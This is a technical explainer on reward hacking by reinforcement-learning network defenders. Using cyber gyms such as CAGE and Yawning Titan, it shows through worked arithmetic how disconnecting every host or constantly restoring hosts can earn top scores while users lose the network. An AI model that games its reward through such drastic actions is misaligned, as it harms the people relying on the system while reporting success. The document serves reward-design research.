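# Reward hacking in reinforcement-learning network defenders: perfect scores from drastic, irreversible actions

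## Reinforcement learning for network defence and the meaning of reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the score. Researchers in autonomous cyber defence use it to train programs that protect computer networks without a human operator making every decision. Such a program looks for signs of intrusion and responds, for instance by wiping an infected machine or disconnecting it from its neighbours. Its designers want a network that no attacker controls and that people can still use, but the program maximises only the score they defined.

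Reward hacking occurs when a program earns more reward while making the network worse. The clearest example in network defence is a program that disconnects every machine, which stops intruders from spreading but also prevents anyone from working. No published experiment appears to document a trained program that reached a constant perfect score in exactly this way. Some studies do describe partial forms, and the designers of at least one simulator took explicit steps to rule out the full case.

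### One step of a simulated defence

The learning program is called an agent, and the agent that protects the network is the defender, or "blue agent" in the literature. The environment is everything else, including the machines (hosts), their users, and the attacker, or "red agent". Suppose the attacker already controls two hosts in a small office network, a laptop and a file server.

The state is the full description of the network at one moment, including which hosts the attacker controls, how vulnerable each host is, and which connections are open. The defender rarely sees all of this. It receives an observation, which is a partial and sometimes mistaken view of the state. Here the observation contains an alert for the file server and nothing for the laptop.

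*Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022) describes the order of events in each step of Yawning Titan, a simulator that the UK government developed. The attacker moves first. Its attack score is 100*s*² / (*s* + 1 − *v*), where *s* is its skill and *v* is the target's vulnerability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score is at least as high as a random number between 0 and 100. An attacker of skill 0.5 therefore scores 25 against a host of vulnerability 0.5 and succeeds one time in four. The simulator then checks whether the attacker has won. Next, the defender chooses one action from a fixed list, such as restoring a file server to a clean condition. The simulator returns a reward, the number that scores the step, and checks whether the defender has won.

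*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative reward values: −2 for a compromised host, −1 for restoring a host, and +0.1 for making no intervention. With those values, the defender earns −3, because the laptop is still compromised and restoring the file server subtracts another point. Doing nothing would have earned −3.9. The −1 represents the disruption to whoever was using the file server, and it is the same whether that was one trainee or the whole payroll department.

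An episode ends after a fixed number of steps or when one side wins, and the simulator then resets the network. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many training methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps later by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 2 that arrives ten steps later counts as only about 0.7 in the current decision.

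A policy is the defender's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action and draws one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The standard formalism is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The process is partially observable when the agent sees observations instead of states, as is nearly always the case in network defence.

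### The attacker, the defender and the users

The most widely used test of such defenders is the second CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge, one of a series of public competitions. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes its network, which has one subnet of non-critical user machines, one of servers that support them, and one with the operational server that keeps a factory running. The attacker starts each episode with full control of one user machine. To do real damage, it has to find other hosts, discover what services they run, exploit a weakness, escalate to root access (full administrative control), and finally disrupt the operational server.

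The organisers wrote three attackers that follow fixed rules. "B-line" is given the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. "Meander", without the layout, works through each subnet host by host. "Sleep" never attacks, which tests whether a defender can recognise a quiet network. Episodes last 30, 50 or 100 steps, and the score is the undiscounted sum of rewards.

At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions, most of which pair a type of action with a particular host. The first five types below come from CAGE Challenge 2. The last, isolation, comes from Yawning Titan; Kiely and colleagues list no isolation action for CAGE Challenge 2.

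| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Sweeps the whole network for malicious activity |
| Analyse | Examines one host in depth |
| Remove | Clears the attacker from a host, but fails once the attacker has root access |
| Restore | Returns a host to a known good state, and clears the attacker even from root |
| Decoy | Sets up a fake service as a trap |
| Isolate | Disables every connection to and from a host, until the defender reconnects it |

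Decoys are modelled on the deceptive "canaries" in real networks, which, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), are used to detect and delay attackers. In *CAGE Challenge 4*, a later round of the competition, an attempt to exploit a decoy automatically fails and alerts the defender.

The third agent is the user agent (the "green agent"), which simulates legitimate activity. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes the user agent of CAGE Challenge 2 as a source of false positives, because its ordinary work sets off alarms that the defender has to tell from real ones. In CAGE Challenge 4 the user agents also have work that can fail, and an attacker with elevated privileges can make it fail far more often. A user agent that only sets off false alarms makes detection harder but gives the defender no reason to keep users connected. Hicks and colleagues warn that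 without simulated users a defender may learn to stop attacks while badly disrupting normal traffic. That risk probably remains where simulated users exist but the reward doesn't depend on whether they get their work done.

### Why defenders train in simulators

A cyber gym is a simulated network in which defenders train and receive scores. CAGE Challenge 2 runs on one called CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym), and Yawning Titan is another. They differ mainly in how much detail they model. CybORG models operating systems, user accounts and processes. Yawning Titan reduces a network to a graph of nodes with a few attributes each, so researchers can set up a new network quickly and test an idea on modest hardware.

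Reinforcement learning agents learn by making mistakes, and the owners of a live network cannot accept thousands of them. Recorded data is also unsuitable. Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) point out in *CybORG* that an attacker varies its actions in a complex environment, and that a static data set cannot respond to what the defender does. They proposed doing most of the training in a fast simulation and then testing the result in an emulation, a network of virtual machines running real security tools.

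Standen and colleagues tested this plan with an attacking agent, not a defender, on a scenario with three hosts. They trained 21 agents in simulation and ran each one ten times in the emulation. Of the 210 runs, 139 succeeded, about 66%. Four agents never succeeded. One agent failed because it did not route its attack around a firewall, and the researchers think it had probably learned to rely on an artefact in the simulator's observations that the emulator did not reproduce. The experiment was small, but it illustrates the general hazard that agents learn from a simulator's flaws and cannot learn about anything it leaves out.

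### What counts as reward hacking

The objective in network defence is a network that no attacker controls and that its users can still use. A learning algorithm cannot optimise that objective directly, so designers write a proxy reward, a formula that a simulator can compute at every step, and hope that a policy that does well on the formula also does well on the objective. Hicks and colleagues use the term reward hacking for when an agent maximises reward without producing a valid defensive policy.

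An older case from outside security resembles the disconnected network. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games. It was not a reinforcement-learning agent. It took a short recording of a human player, identified the locations in the console's memory whose values tended to rise during play, and searched for button presses that would raise them further. In Tetris, it stacked pieces badly and completed no lines, perhaps, Murphy suggests, because every placed piece earned a few points immediately. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused and never unpaused, which avoided the loss but also stopped play.

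Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the informal idea into a definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. The policy π′ does not have to be the best one, or even a good one.

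Some omissions from a reward are harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of equal value to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy while being worse for the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Omissions make a reward hackable when what the designer left out can outweigh what the designer put in, and in network defence, everybody's access to the network can easily outweigh one infected laptop.

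How often is a pair of rewards unhackable? Over the set of all stochastic policies, almost never. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards are unhackable on that set, then either one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected return, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward and leaves out the equivalent ones.)

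The reason is that expected return is a linear function of a policy's visit counts, which measure how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each policy can be represented as a point in the space of visit counts, and each reward function has one direction in which return increases fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step increases return on one and decreases it on the other. When the set of policies extends in every direction around the starting point, there is a policy at the end of that step.

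The theorem covers finite Markov decision processes, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and sets of policies that do not change over time and have nonzero volume as a set. On a finite set, such as the set of all deterministic policies, there are unhackable pairs of reward functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent, provided at least two policies have different visit counts. The theorem still applies to the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both have volume.

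A reward that ignores the users is hackable with respect to one that counts them, but so is nearly every other proxy, including quite good ones. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however slight the loss and however unlikely training is to arrive at either policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to produce hacking. Their proof also does not extend to partially observable tasks, and most cyber gyms are partially observable. The definition is still useful because it specifies what to compare, namely two policies on two measures, and researchers continue to use it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply it to the training of language models and ask what matters in practice, which is whether training actually moves from one such policy to the other,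 so that reward rises while real performance falls.

### Failures that look similar

Reward tampering means that the agent corrupts the process that generates its reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that holds the score. A defender that disconnects hosts isn't tampering, because the simulator computes the reward exactly as its designers intended. The fault is in the formula. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the line between tampering and other ways of gaming a reward somewhat imprecise. For example, Yawning Titan records both whether the attacker controls each host and whether the defender has noticed. If a designer computed the penalty from the second record, a defender could improve its score by not looking for compromised hosts. It seems defensible to call this either tampering with a sensor or gaming a bad formula.

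In goal misgeneralisation, unlike reward hacking, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a goal that merely coincides with the right one during training. For example, a defender trained on networks where the critical server always has the same address may learn to protect that address. If the server then moved, the defender would competently guard the wrong machine. It would score poorly in the new network under a correct reward, whereas a defender that hacks its reward would still score well.

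Finally, some strategies are merely surprising. Murphy's program found that Super Mario Bros. counts any contact with an enemy while Mario is moving downward as a stomp, even when the enemy is above him. It used the bug to reach a platform he would otherwise have missed, which delighted Murphy because he wanted Mario to get further. In Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about a thousand frames when the situation looked grim, until its random search found a promising sequence of moves. It then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters. The program had also paused in Tetris, with an absurd result, but in Bubble Bobble it resumed play and made progress. Similarly, isolating a machine does not by itself show that a defender has hacked its reward, since security staff routinely cut infected machines off from a network. Whether it has depends on what the isolation prevented and what the users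 lost.

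## A worked example: a perfect score from disconnecting every host

A small invented model shows how disconnecting a whole network can become the best policy under a reward that looks sensible. Its figures come from arithmetic, and nobody has trained a defender in it.

### The model

An office network has 10 hosts, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The attacker starts outside the network. In each step, the defender moves first and the attacker second. The simulator then computes the reward, which is 1 if the attacker controls no host and 0 otherwise, so the highest possible return is 100. The defender can take the usual actions, such as restoring a host, or isolate all 10 hosts in a single action. Isolation keeps the attacker out of a host until the defender reconnects it, and the reward includes no penalty for isolation.

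Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used this reward in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They trained defenders in Yawning Titan over episodes of 100 steps, with a reward of 1 for each step that left no node compromised. They recommend simple rewards like this because the resulting defenders lost fewer nodes on average than defenders trained on elaborate lists of penalties. They did not give the defenders an action for isolating nodes.

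One of their configurations is close to the model: it has 10 nodes and a defender that moves first and can place decoys. All 25 training runs produced a defender that lost no nodes, which implies a return of 100 in every episode. Across all network sizes, defenders trained with this reward and turn order placed a decoy in about 99% of steps. The experiment had no simulated users, so it cannot show whether placing decoys this often would have bothered anyone.

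In the model, each step also has a true score, which measures the true objective of a clean network that people can still use. This score is the share of hosts that users can reach, or 0 if the attacker controls any host.

### Two policies and their scores

Under the first policy, mass isolation, the defender isolates all ten hosts at step 1 and does nothing afterwards. The attacker never reaches a host, so the reward is 1 at every step and the return is 100 in every episode, with zero variance.

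Under the second, selective policy, the defender investigates alerts, restores the hosts that look infected, and never isolates anything. Suppose each step ends with a clean network with probability 0.97, independently of the other steps. The number of clean steps then follows a binomial distribution with mean 100 × 0.97 = 97, variance 100 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 2.91, and standard deviation of about 1.7. This is a good defender, but only about one in 21 of its episodes is perfect, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.048.

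| Policy | Mean proxy return | Standard deviation | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass isolation | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective | 97 | 1.7 | 97 |

The independence assumption affects only the standard deviation. In a real network, one missed intrusion would probably cause several bad steps in a row. The selective policy's returns would then vary more, but their mean would still be 97 as long as 3% of steps were bad overall.

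The two policies meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair, because moving from the selective policy to mass isolation raises the proxy return from 97 to 100 but lowers the true return from 97 to 0. Mass isolation has the highest possible proxy return and the lowest possible true return, so a better learning algorithm would make the outcome worse.

Nearly every proxy is hackable in that sense, so a stricter test is useful. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then leads to a lower true return than the base policy's.

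If the selective policy is the base policy, the proxy and the true reward are equal at every step, because the policy never isolates a host. Their correlation is therefore exactly 1, yet optimising the proxy lowers the true score from 97 to 0. Anyone who validated the reward on records of competent defence would find a perfect match between reward and objective, because the records would contain no step in which the whole network was offline. Laidlaw and colleagues allow for this in their definition, which lets the two rewards differ by any amount in states that the base policy never reaches.

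The number 100 is arbitrary. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step changes the returns to 0 and −3 without changing their ranking. CAGE Challenge 2 uses a scale of this kind. Kiely and colleagues note that its theoretical maximum is zero, so a perfect score in a cyber gym may be a reward of zero at every step.

### What isolation would have to cost

The obvious repair is to charge for isolation. How high does the charge have to be?

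Mass isolation outscores the selective policy only by the reward that the selective policy loses to the attacker, which is *g* = 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 per step. Over an episode of *T* steps, this gain is *gT*, or 3 points when *T* = 100. The penalty has to exceed that gain, and the designer can apply it in two ways.

A recurring charge subtracts an amount *c* for every isolated host at every step. Mass isolation then earns 1 − 10*c* per step, while the selective policy still earns 1 − *g* on average. The selective policy comes out ahead when

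*c* > *g*/10 = 0.003.

The length of the episode does not appear in the formula, because the gain and the charge grow at the same rate.

A one-off charge subtracts an amount *k* for each host at the moment of isolation and nothing afterwards. Mass isolation earns *T* − 10*k* over the episode, and the selective policy earns (1 − *g*)*T*. The selective policy comes out ahead when

*k* > *gT*/10.

This threshold is 0.3 for a 100-step episode and 3 for a 1,000-step episode. The table compares two penalties that look equally strict in the shorter episode.

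| Charge for isolation | Mass isolation, 100 steps | Selective, 100 steps | Mass isolation, 1,000 steps | Selective, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 | 1,000 | 970 |
| 1 per host, once | 90 | 97 | 990 | 970 |
| 0.01 per host per step | 90 | 97 | 900 | 970 |

With a one-off penalty and *k* = 1, isolating every host loses ten points once and gives complete protection for the rest of the episode. Mass isolation therefore scores higher once the episode exceeds 10*k*/*g* steps, which is about 333. A designer could tune the penalty on short episodes, see sensible behaviour, and then lengthen the episodes past that threshold for realism. Mass isolation would then be the higher-scoring policy again, even though the reward function had not changed.

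Designers may naturally want longer episodes. Hicks and colleagues point out that operational networks run without resets, and they ask designers to justify a fixed episode length instead of adopting one by default. On a network that never resets, no one-off penalty for disconnecting hosts would be large enough to deter a defender that didn't discount future rewards.

One-time penalties suit some actions. In CAGE Challenge 2, according to *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), restoring a host disrupts its service for one time step, so a single penalty covers all the harm. The harm from isolating a host continues until somebody reconnects it, and a one-time penalty gives the defender no reason to reconnect it, because keeping the host offline adds no further penalty.

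Existing simulators can apply both immediate and recurring penalties. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cyberwheel cyber gym, in which each action has separate entries for immediate and recurring reward. A designer can also penalize the loss of service directly, without specifying the action that caused it. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a reward for CAGE Challenge 4 that subtracts a measure of each service's unreliability at every time step, from 0 for fully reliable to 1 for inactive, so the defender keeps losing points while a service is down.

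A recurring charge above 0.003 guarantees only that the selective policy scores better than mass isolation. Other policies may still beat it. Suppose a single exposed web server accounts for the entire 3% risk. Permanently isolating that server gains the full 0.03 per step and incurs the charge for only one host, so the charge would have to exceed 0.03, ten times the earlier threshold, to prevent this. The true score would be 90, because nine of the ten hosts remain reachable, compared with 97 for the selective policy. Setting *c* to 0.01 would stop the total shutdown, but the defender might still take the web server offline permanently.

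The threshold also depends on how good the alternative is. If a half-trained selective defender keeps the network clean in only 60% of steps, mass isolation has an advantage of 0.4 per step, and the recurring charge would have to exceed 0.04 to outweigh it. Above 0.1, a fully isolated network earns a negative reward at each step, so even doing nothing would score better.

### Discounted returns

With a discount factor γ and a very long episode, a gain of *g* at every step is worth *g*/(1 − γ) at the start, instead of *gT*. Bates and colleagues use this formula to value a network that stays fully compromised. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.92, that value is −1/0.08 = −12.5.

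The one-off charge therefore has to satisfy

*k* > *g*/(10(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99, which Bates et al. and Mukherjee et al. both used, the threshold is 0.3. With γ = 0.999, it is 3. In an episode of *T* steps, the right-hand side is multiplied by 1 − γ^*T*, which lowers the threshold at γ = 0.99 to about 0.19 for 100 steps and leaves it at 0.3 for 1,000. The threshold for a recurring penalty is *g*/10 at any discount factor, because discounting reduces the gain and the penalty equally.

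Discounting thus keeps long episodes from weakening a one-off penalty, but it makes the penalty's effect depend on γ, a training setting that researchers often choose for other reasons. *Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023) compared γ = 0.99 with γ = 0.75 in Yawning Titan to see how the learning algorithms would respond. In the model, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.75 would cut the one-off threshold from 0.3 to 0.012. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) tried γ values of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 for one of its algorithms while searching for the settings that gave the highest reward. The corresponding thresholds run from 0.02 to 0.06.

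The discounted return used in training can also rank policies differently from the undiscounted total that researchers report. In an episode of 1,000 steps, with a one-off penalty of 1 per host and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 90 for mass isolation and 97 for the selective policy, so training should favour the selective policy. The undiscounted totals are 990 and 970, so someone comparing total scores would choose the defender that shut the network down.

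### Changing the assumptions

The model is simplified to make the arithmetic easy. Small changes to its assumptions could remove the perfect 100 and the zero variance, but they are less likely to change which policy scores higher, particularly in long episodes.

Suppose first that the attacker already controls one host when the episode begins. Isolating the host may not remove the attacker. Tholl and colleagues added an isolation action to CAGE Challenge 2 that blocks the attacker's moves to and from a host but leaves its session there intact, so the attacker can resume once the defender reconnects the host. Under this rule, isolating every host and then doing nothing would earn 0 at every step of the model, because the attacker would still control its one host. The variance would again be zero, but the return would be the worst possible.

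A small change to the policy brings the high score back. The defender isolates all ten hosts at step 1 and restores the infected one at step 2. This assumes that it knows which host is infected and can restore a host that is offline. It loses the reward for step 1 and earns 1 at each of the other 99 steps. If it has to search for the infected host, it loses more steps, but a selective defender would also have to search, and the attacker could spread during that search.

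In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender can never remove the attacker from the user machine where the attack starts. A reward that required every host to be clean would therefore always be zero, and every policy would get the same score. Kiely and colleagues avoid this by excluding that machine from the penalty for compromised hosts. With the same exemption in the model, disconnecting every host would score 100 again.

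Turn order has a similar effect. If the attacker moves first, it may take a host before the defender acts. The defender then isolates every host, restores the compromised one at step 2, and finishes with 99. If the first attack fails, the defender finishes with 100, so the return varies slightly between episodes. Bates and colleagues found that turn order can also hide intrusions from the reward. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained on the reward of 1 per clean step restored a node at all 100 steps and averaged a return of 100.0. The attacker still took about 0.9 nodes per step, but the defender restored them before the simulator computed the reward. This was the best result possible under that turn order, but the perfect score did not mean that the attacker had stayed out.

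In all these cases, a shutdown that loses *L* steps of reward before it takes full effect still beats the selective policy whenever *L* < *gT*. This limit is 3 steps in an episode of 100 and 30 steps in an episode of 1,000. Lost steps act like a one-off penalty, so they reduce the penalty that a designer has to set. With *L* = 1 and *T* = 100, the threshold for a one-off penalty falls from 0.3 to 0.2 per host, and the threshold for a recurring penalty falls from 0.003 to 0.002.

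The same rule covers a defender that can isolate only one host at a time, as in Acuto and colleagues' version of Yawning Titan. Isolating all ten hosts takes ten steps, and in the worst case the attacker compromises nine of them before the defender can isolate them. Restoring those nine takes nine more steps, so the network is first clean at step 19. The return is 82 in an episode of 100 steps, well below the selective policy's 97, but 982 in an episode of 1,000 steps, above the selective policy's 970. A real attacker would probably be slower, and the defender could also choose which hosts to isolate first. In Acuto and colleagues' 18-node network, the attacker starts from one of three entry nodes, so isolating those three first might confine it early.

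The true score hardly improves in any of these variations. If the defender isolates one host per step, users lose a tenth of the network with each step, and the true score over the whole episode is at most 4.5.

The last assumption to relax is that the selective defender never isolates a host. If it instead makes five isolations per 100 steps, each lasting four steps, and still keeps 97% of steps clean, 0.2 hosts are offline on average and the true score falls only to about 95.

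The recurring threshold barely changes. The selective defender is now penalized for 0.2 hosts at each step and mass isolation for 10, so the condition becomes *c* > 0.03/9.8, or about 0.0031. The one-off threshold doubles to 0.6. In 100 steps the selective defender incurs *k* five times and mass isolation incurs it ten times, so 5*k* has to exceed 3.

In a 200-step episode, the selective defender also makes ten isolations, so both policies incur the same total penalty. Mass isolation therefore stays 6 points ahead however large the one-time penalty for each isolation is. Raising that penalty further would only help a third policy that never isolates a host, even when an attacker is active on it.

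## How published reward functions price drastic actions

A published reward function lists the penalty for each action and each compromised host. These penalties can be used to calculate the score of an indiscriminate defender, such as one that restores a host at every step or disconnects the whole network, and compare it with the scores of trained defenders. The totals below for such policies are calculated from the published penalties, not measured in experiments.

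### Restoring hosts in CAGE Challenge 2

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists the penalties in CAGE Challenge 2. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for every ordinary host on which the attacker has administrator access, and 1 point for every such server. It loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and 1 point whenever it restores a host. The paper lists no penalty for the other defensive actions.

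Restoring a host at every step therefore costs 100 points over 100 steps, before counting any damage by the attacker. The organisers supplied a baseline defender trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, along with three untrained ones. *Beyond CAGE* reproduces their scores, of which these are for 100 steps:

| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
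|---|---|---|
| PPO baseline | −30.19 | −22.21 |
| Restore heuristic | −184.34 | −192.63 |
| Random actions | −726.92 | −566.41 |
| No action | −1,134.03 | −972.43 |

The penalty is large enough to deter constant restoration, which would lose more than three times as much reward as the PPO baseline lost against B-line. Constant restoration would still score far better than doing nothing, so the penalty deters it only once the defender has learned something better.

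The restore heuristic is a milder policy that reacts to the latest observation. It lost 184 points to the B-line attacker. A defender takes one action per step, so restoring can account for at most 100 of those points. The attacker caused at least the other 84, so the heuristic wasn't keeping the network clean.

Foley and colleagues explain that the attacker has a permanent foothold on its first machine "to prevent trivial defence strategies". If a defender could remove the foothold, it could restore the machine at step 1, lose 1 point, and face no attacker for the rest of the episode. For comparison, the runner-up in the competition, a group of PPO ensembles described in *Beyond CAGE*, lost 11.5 points to B-line.

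Bates and colleagues compared two rewards in MiniCAGE, a faster reimplementation of CAGE Challenge 2. The standard reward penalizes restoring a host. The other gave 1 point for each step with no compromised nodes and the attacker confined to the user subnet. Defenders trained on the second reward restored hosts less often, even though it didn't penalize restoring. The attacker escalated its privileges on enterprise machines 1.31 times per episode against them, compared with 21.80 times against defenders trained on the standard reward.

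The penalties may explain this. Restoring a user machine loses the defender 1 point and avoids a penalty of 0.1 per step, so it takes ten steps to make up for the lost point, unless the restore also stops the attacker from moving on. Defenders trained with those penalties may have neglected the user machines and then had to restore servers repeatedly. Their one clear advantage was on the operational server, which the attacker disrupted 0.03 times per episode, compared with 0.28 under the simpler reward. The standard reward deducts 10 points for that disruption, whereas the simpler one only withholds the 1 point it would otherwise give.

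### Isolation added to CAGE Challenge 2

The original list of penalties has no isolation action, so it cannot be used to tell whether a shutdown would improve the score. Tholl and colleagues' extension sets the penalty for isolation at 0.2 points for a user host, 0.4 for an enterprise host and 0.5 for an operational host. A defender that isolates five user, three enterprise and four operational hosts therefore loses 1.0 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 4.2 points.

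Tholl and colleagues do not say whether the defender receives this penalty once or at every step while the host is offline. If all twelve hosts were offline for a whole 100-step episode, the total would be 4.2 points if the penalty applied once and 420 if it applied at every step. Their episodes lasted 32 steps, and a defender can isolate only one host per step, so the table is based on the assumption that it isolates the hosts one by one, starting with the smallest penalty.

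| Hosts isolated | Charged once | Charged every step, 32 steps | Charged every step, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 4.2 | 106 | 392 |
| Only the attacker's first machine | 0.2 | 6.4 | 20 |

In the first search over training settings, the best PPO defender averaged about −48 on the original reward scale. A complete shutdown would easily beat that score if the penalty applied once, but would score far worse if the penalty recurred. The attacker might seize a host or two before the shutdown was complete, and isolation does not remove an attacker already present. However, a captured user machine would lower the score by about 3 points over 32 steps, or 1 point if the defender restored it, which is too little to change the comparison.

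A recurring penalty does not rule out the policy in the second row of the table. Every attack initially comes from the attacker's first machine, so isolating it at step 1 would confine the attacker for the whole episode, for a penalty of at most 6.4 points. The rule that the defender cannot clean this machine does not prevent this if the defender can still isolate it, and Tholl and colleagues do not specify whether it can.

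Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) note in *CybORG++* that the attacker's first machine does not function as a proper user host, so cutting it off would inconvenience nobody in this simulator. But a defender that learned to cut it off would get little practice at stopping an intrusion that had already spread.

Tholl and colleagues report that PPO performed about equally well in the original and extended environments. This is weak evidence that the trained defender did not learn the shutdown with a 4.2-point penalty, which should have scored visibly better. But they don't report how often the defender isolated or reconnected hosts, so the result is hard to interpret.

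They also rescaled the reward so that a step with no penalties earns 2.5 points and the worst step they recorded under random play, −13.1, earns −2.5. When every episode has the same length, this rescaling leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it changes how the scores look. A completely disconnected but otherwise clean network would earn about +0.9 at every step, even with the recurring penalty.

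### Isolation in Yawning Titan

Acuto and colleagues used a much larger penalty. In their version of Yawning Titan, the defender loses 10 points for isolating a node and 1 for restoring one. Reconnecting a node has no penalty and earns 5 points if it reduces the number of isolated nodes. Doing nothing earns 0.5 points, unless many nodes are infected. The defender gains 100 points if it survives for 500 steps and loses 100 if the attacker takes more than 80% of the network.

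Suppose a defender isolates all *N* nodes, one per step, and then does nothing until it wins. Its score is

−10*N* + 0.5(500 − *N*) + 100 = 350 − 10.5*N*.

The table compares this with the end-of-training scores that Acuto and colleagues report for three learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN. Each range covers three training settings.

| Nodes | Mass isolation | PPO | A2C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
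| 18 | 161 | −130 to −117 | −110 to −99 | −121 to −114 |
| 50 | −175 | −120 to −107 | −353 to −331 | −308 to −235 |
| 100 | −700 | −120 to −100 | −2,220 to −547 | −476 to −400 |

On the smallest network, shutting everything down would outscore every trained defender by more than 250 points. The reward for doing nothing accounts for 241 of the shutdown's points. Designers presumably included it to discourage needless intervention, but here it rewards the defender for leaving the network disconnected. On the larger networks, isolation becomes less attractive because the total penalty for isolating nodes grows with their number while the bonus for winning stays at 100. But even there, when Acuto and colleagues evaluated the PPO defenders again on the 100-node network, the mean score fell to about −2,000, below the −700 for mass isolation.

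The calculation assumes that the attacker gains little while the defender is isolating nodes, which is plausible if the defender starts with the entry nodes. On the 18-node network, an attacker that captured only the three entry nodes would hold 17% of the network. According to Bates and colleagues' summary of Yawning Titan's reward, the penalty for compromised nodes begins only above 30%.

Isolating just the three entry nodes would score 318.5, close to the maximum of 350 for an episode where the defender never has to act. The other 15 nodes could still communicate with each other, but if the entry nodes are the ones facing the internet, nobody outside could reach the network.

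None of the trained defenders scored close to these totals. Discounting is one possible reason. With γ = 0.99, mass isolation of the 18-node network has a discounted return of about −123 from the start, because the penalties come first and the bonus for winning at step 500 shrinks to about 0.7 points. Losing the whole network at step 50 has a discounted return of only about −61. Training should therefore favor a quick defeat over a shutdown, even though a shutdown has the higher undiscounted score.

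Discounting doesn't explain why the defenders didn't adopt the policy of isolating the three entry nodes, which is still worth about +19 after discounting. They may never have discovered it. The simulator may also have rules that stop it from working, since Bates and colleagues mention that the full reward contains conditions missing from their summary. Acuto and colleagues report scores but not how often each defender isolated a node.

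The evidence on restoring nodes is better. Bates and colleagues trained Yawning Titan defenders on two rewards that each subtracted 1 point per compromised node at every step. The second also subtracted 0.5 for restoring a node, 0.25 for placing a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing. When the attacker moved first, defenders restored a node in about 88 of 100 steps without the action penalties and 81 with them. The effect was probably small because the attacker attacked in 90% of steps and always succeeded, and the penalty for leaving a node compromised for one step was twice the penalty for restoring it.

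The penalty for restoring a node was too low to make constant restoration a bad policy. Under the second list of penalties, a defender that restored a node at every step, as those trained on the reward of 1 per clean step did, would earn −50 over 100 steps. Defenders trained on the second list showed somewhat more restraint but averaged about −658.

### Immediate and recurring rewards in Cyberwheel

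*Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024) presents Cyberwheel, an environment built so that researchers could easily redefine the reward. In the version Mukherjee and colleagues used, the reward at each step combines the immediate rewards for the latest actions with the recurring rewards for all actions so far. A recurring reward of 2 for an action at step 1 therefore adds 200 points over 100 steps.

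The defender in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues can place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. It cannot isolate hosts, but its reward values show how recurring rewards affect a defender that repeats one action. Human experts wrote the baseline set of values. The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, for sets that would make the defender more proactive.

| Price list | Place a decoy (immediate, recurring) | Remove a decoy (immediate, recurring) | Do nothing (immediate, recurring) |
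|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' baseline | −20, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Language model, first version | +20, +2 | −10, −2 | −5, −1 |
| Language model, second version | −5, −0.5 | −10, 0 | −5, −1 |

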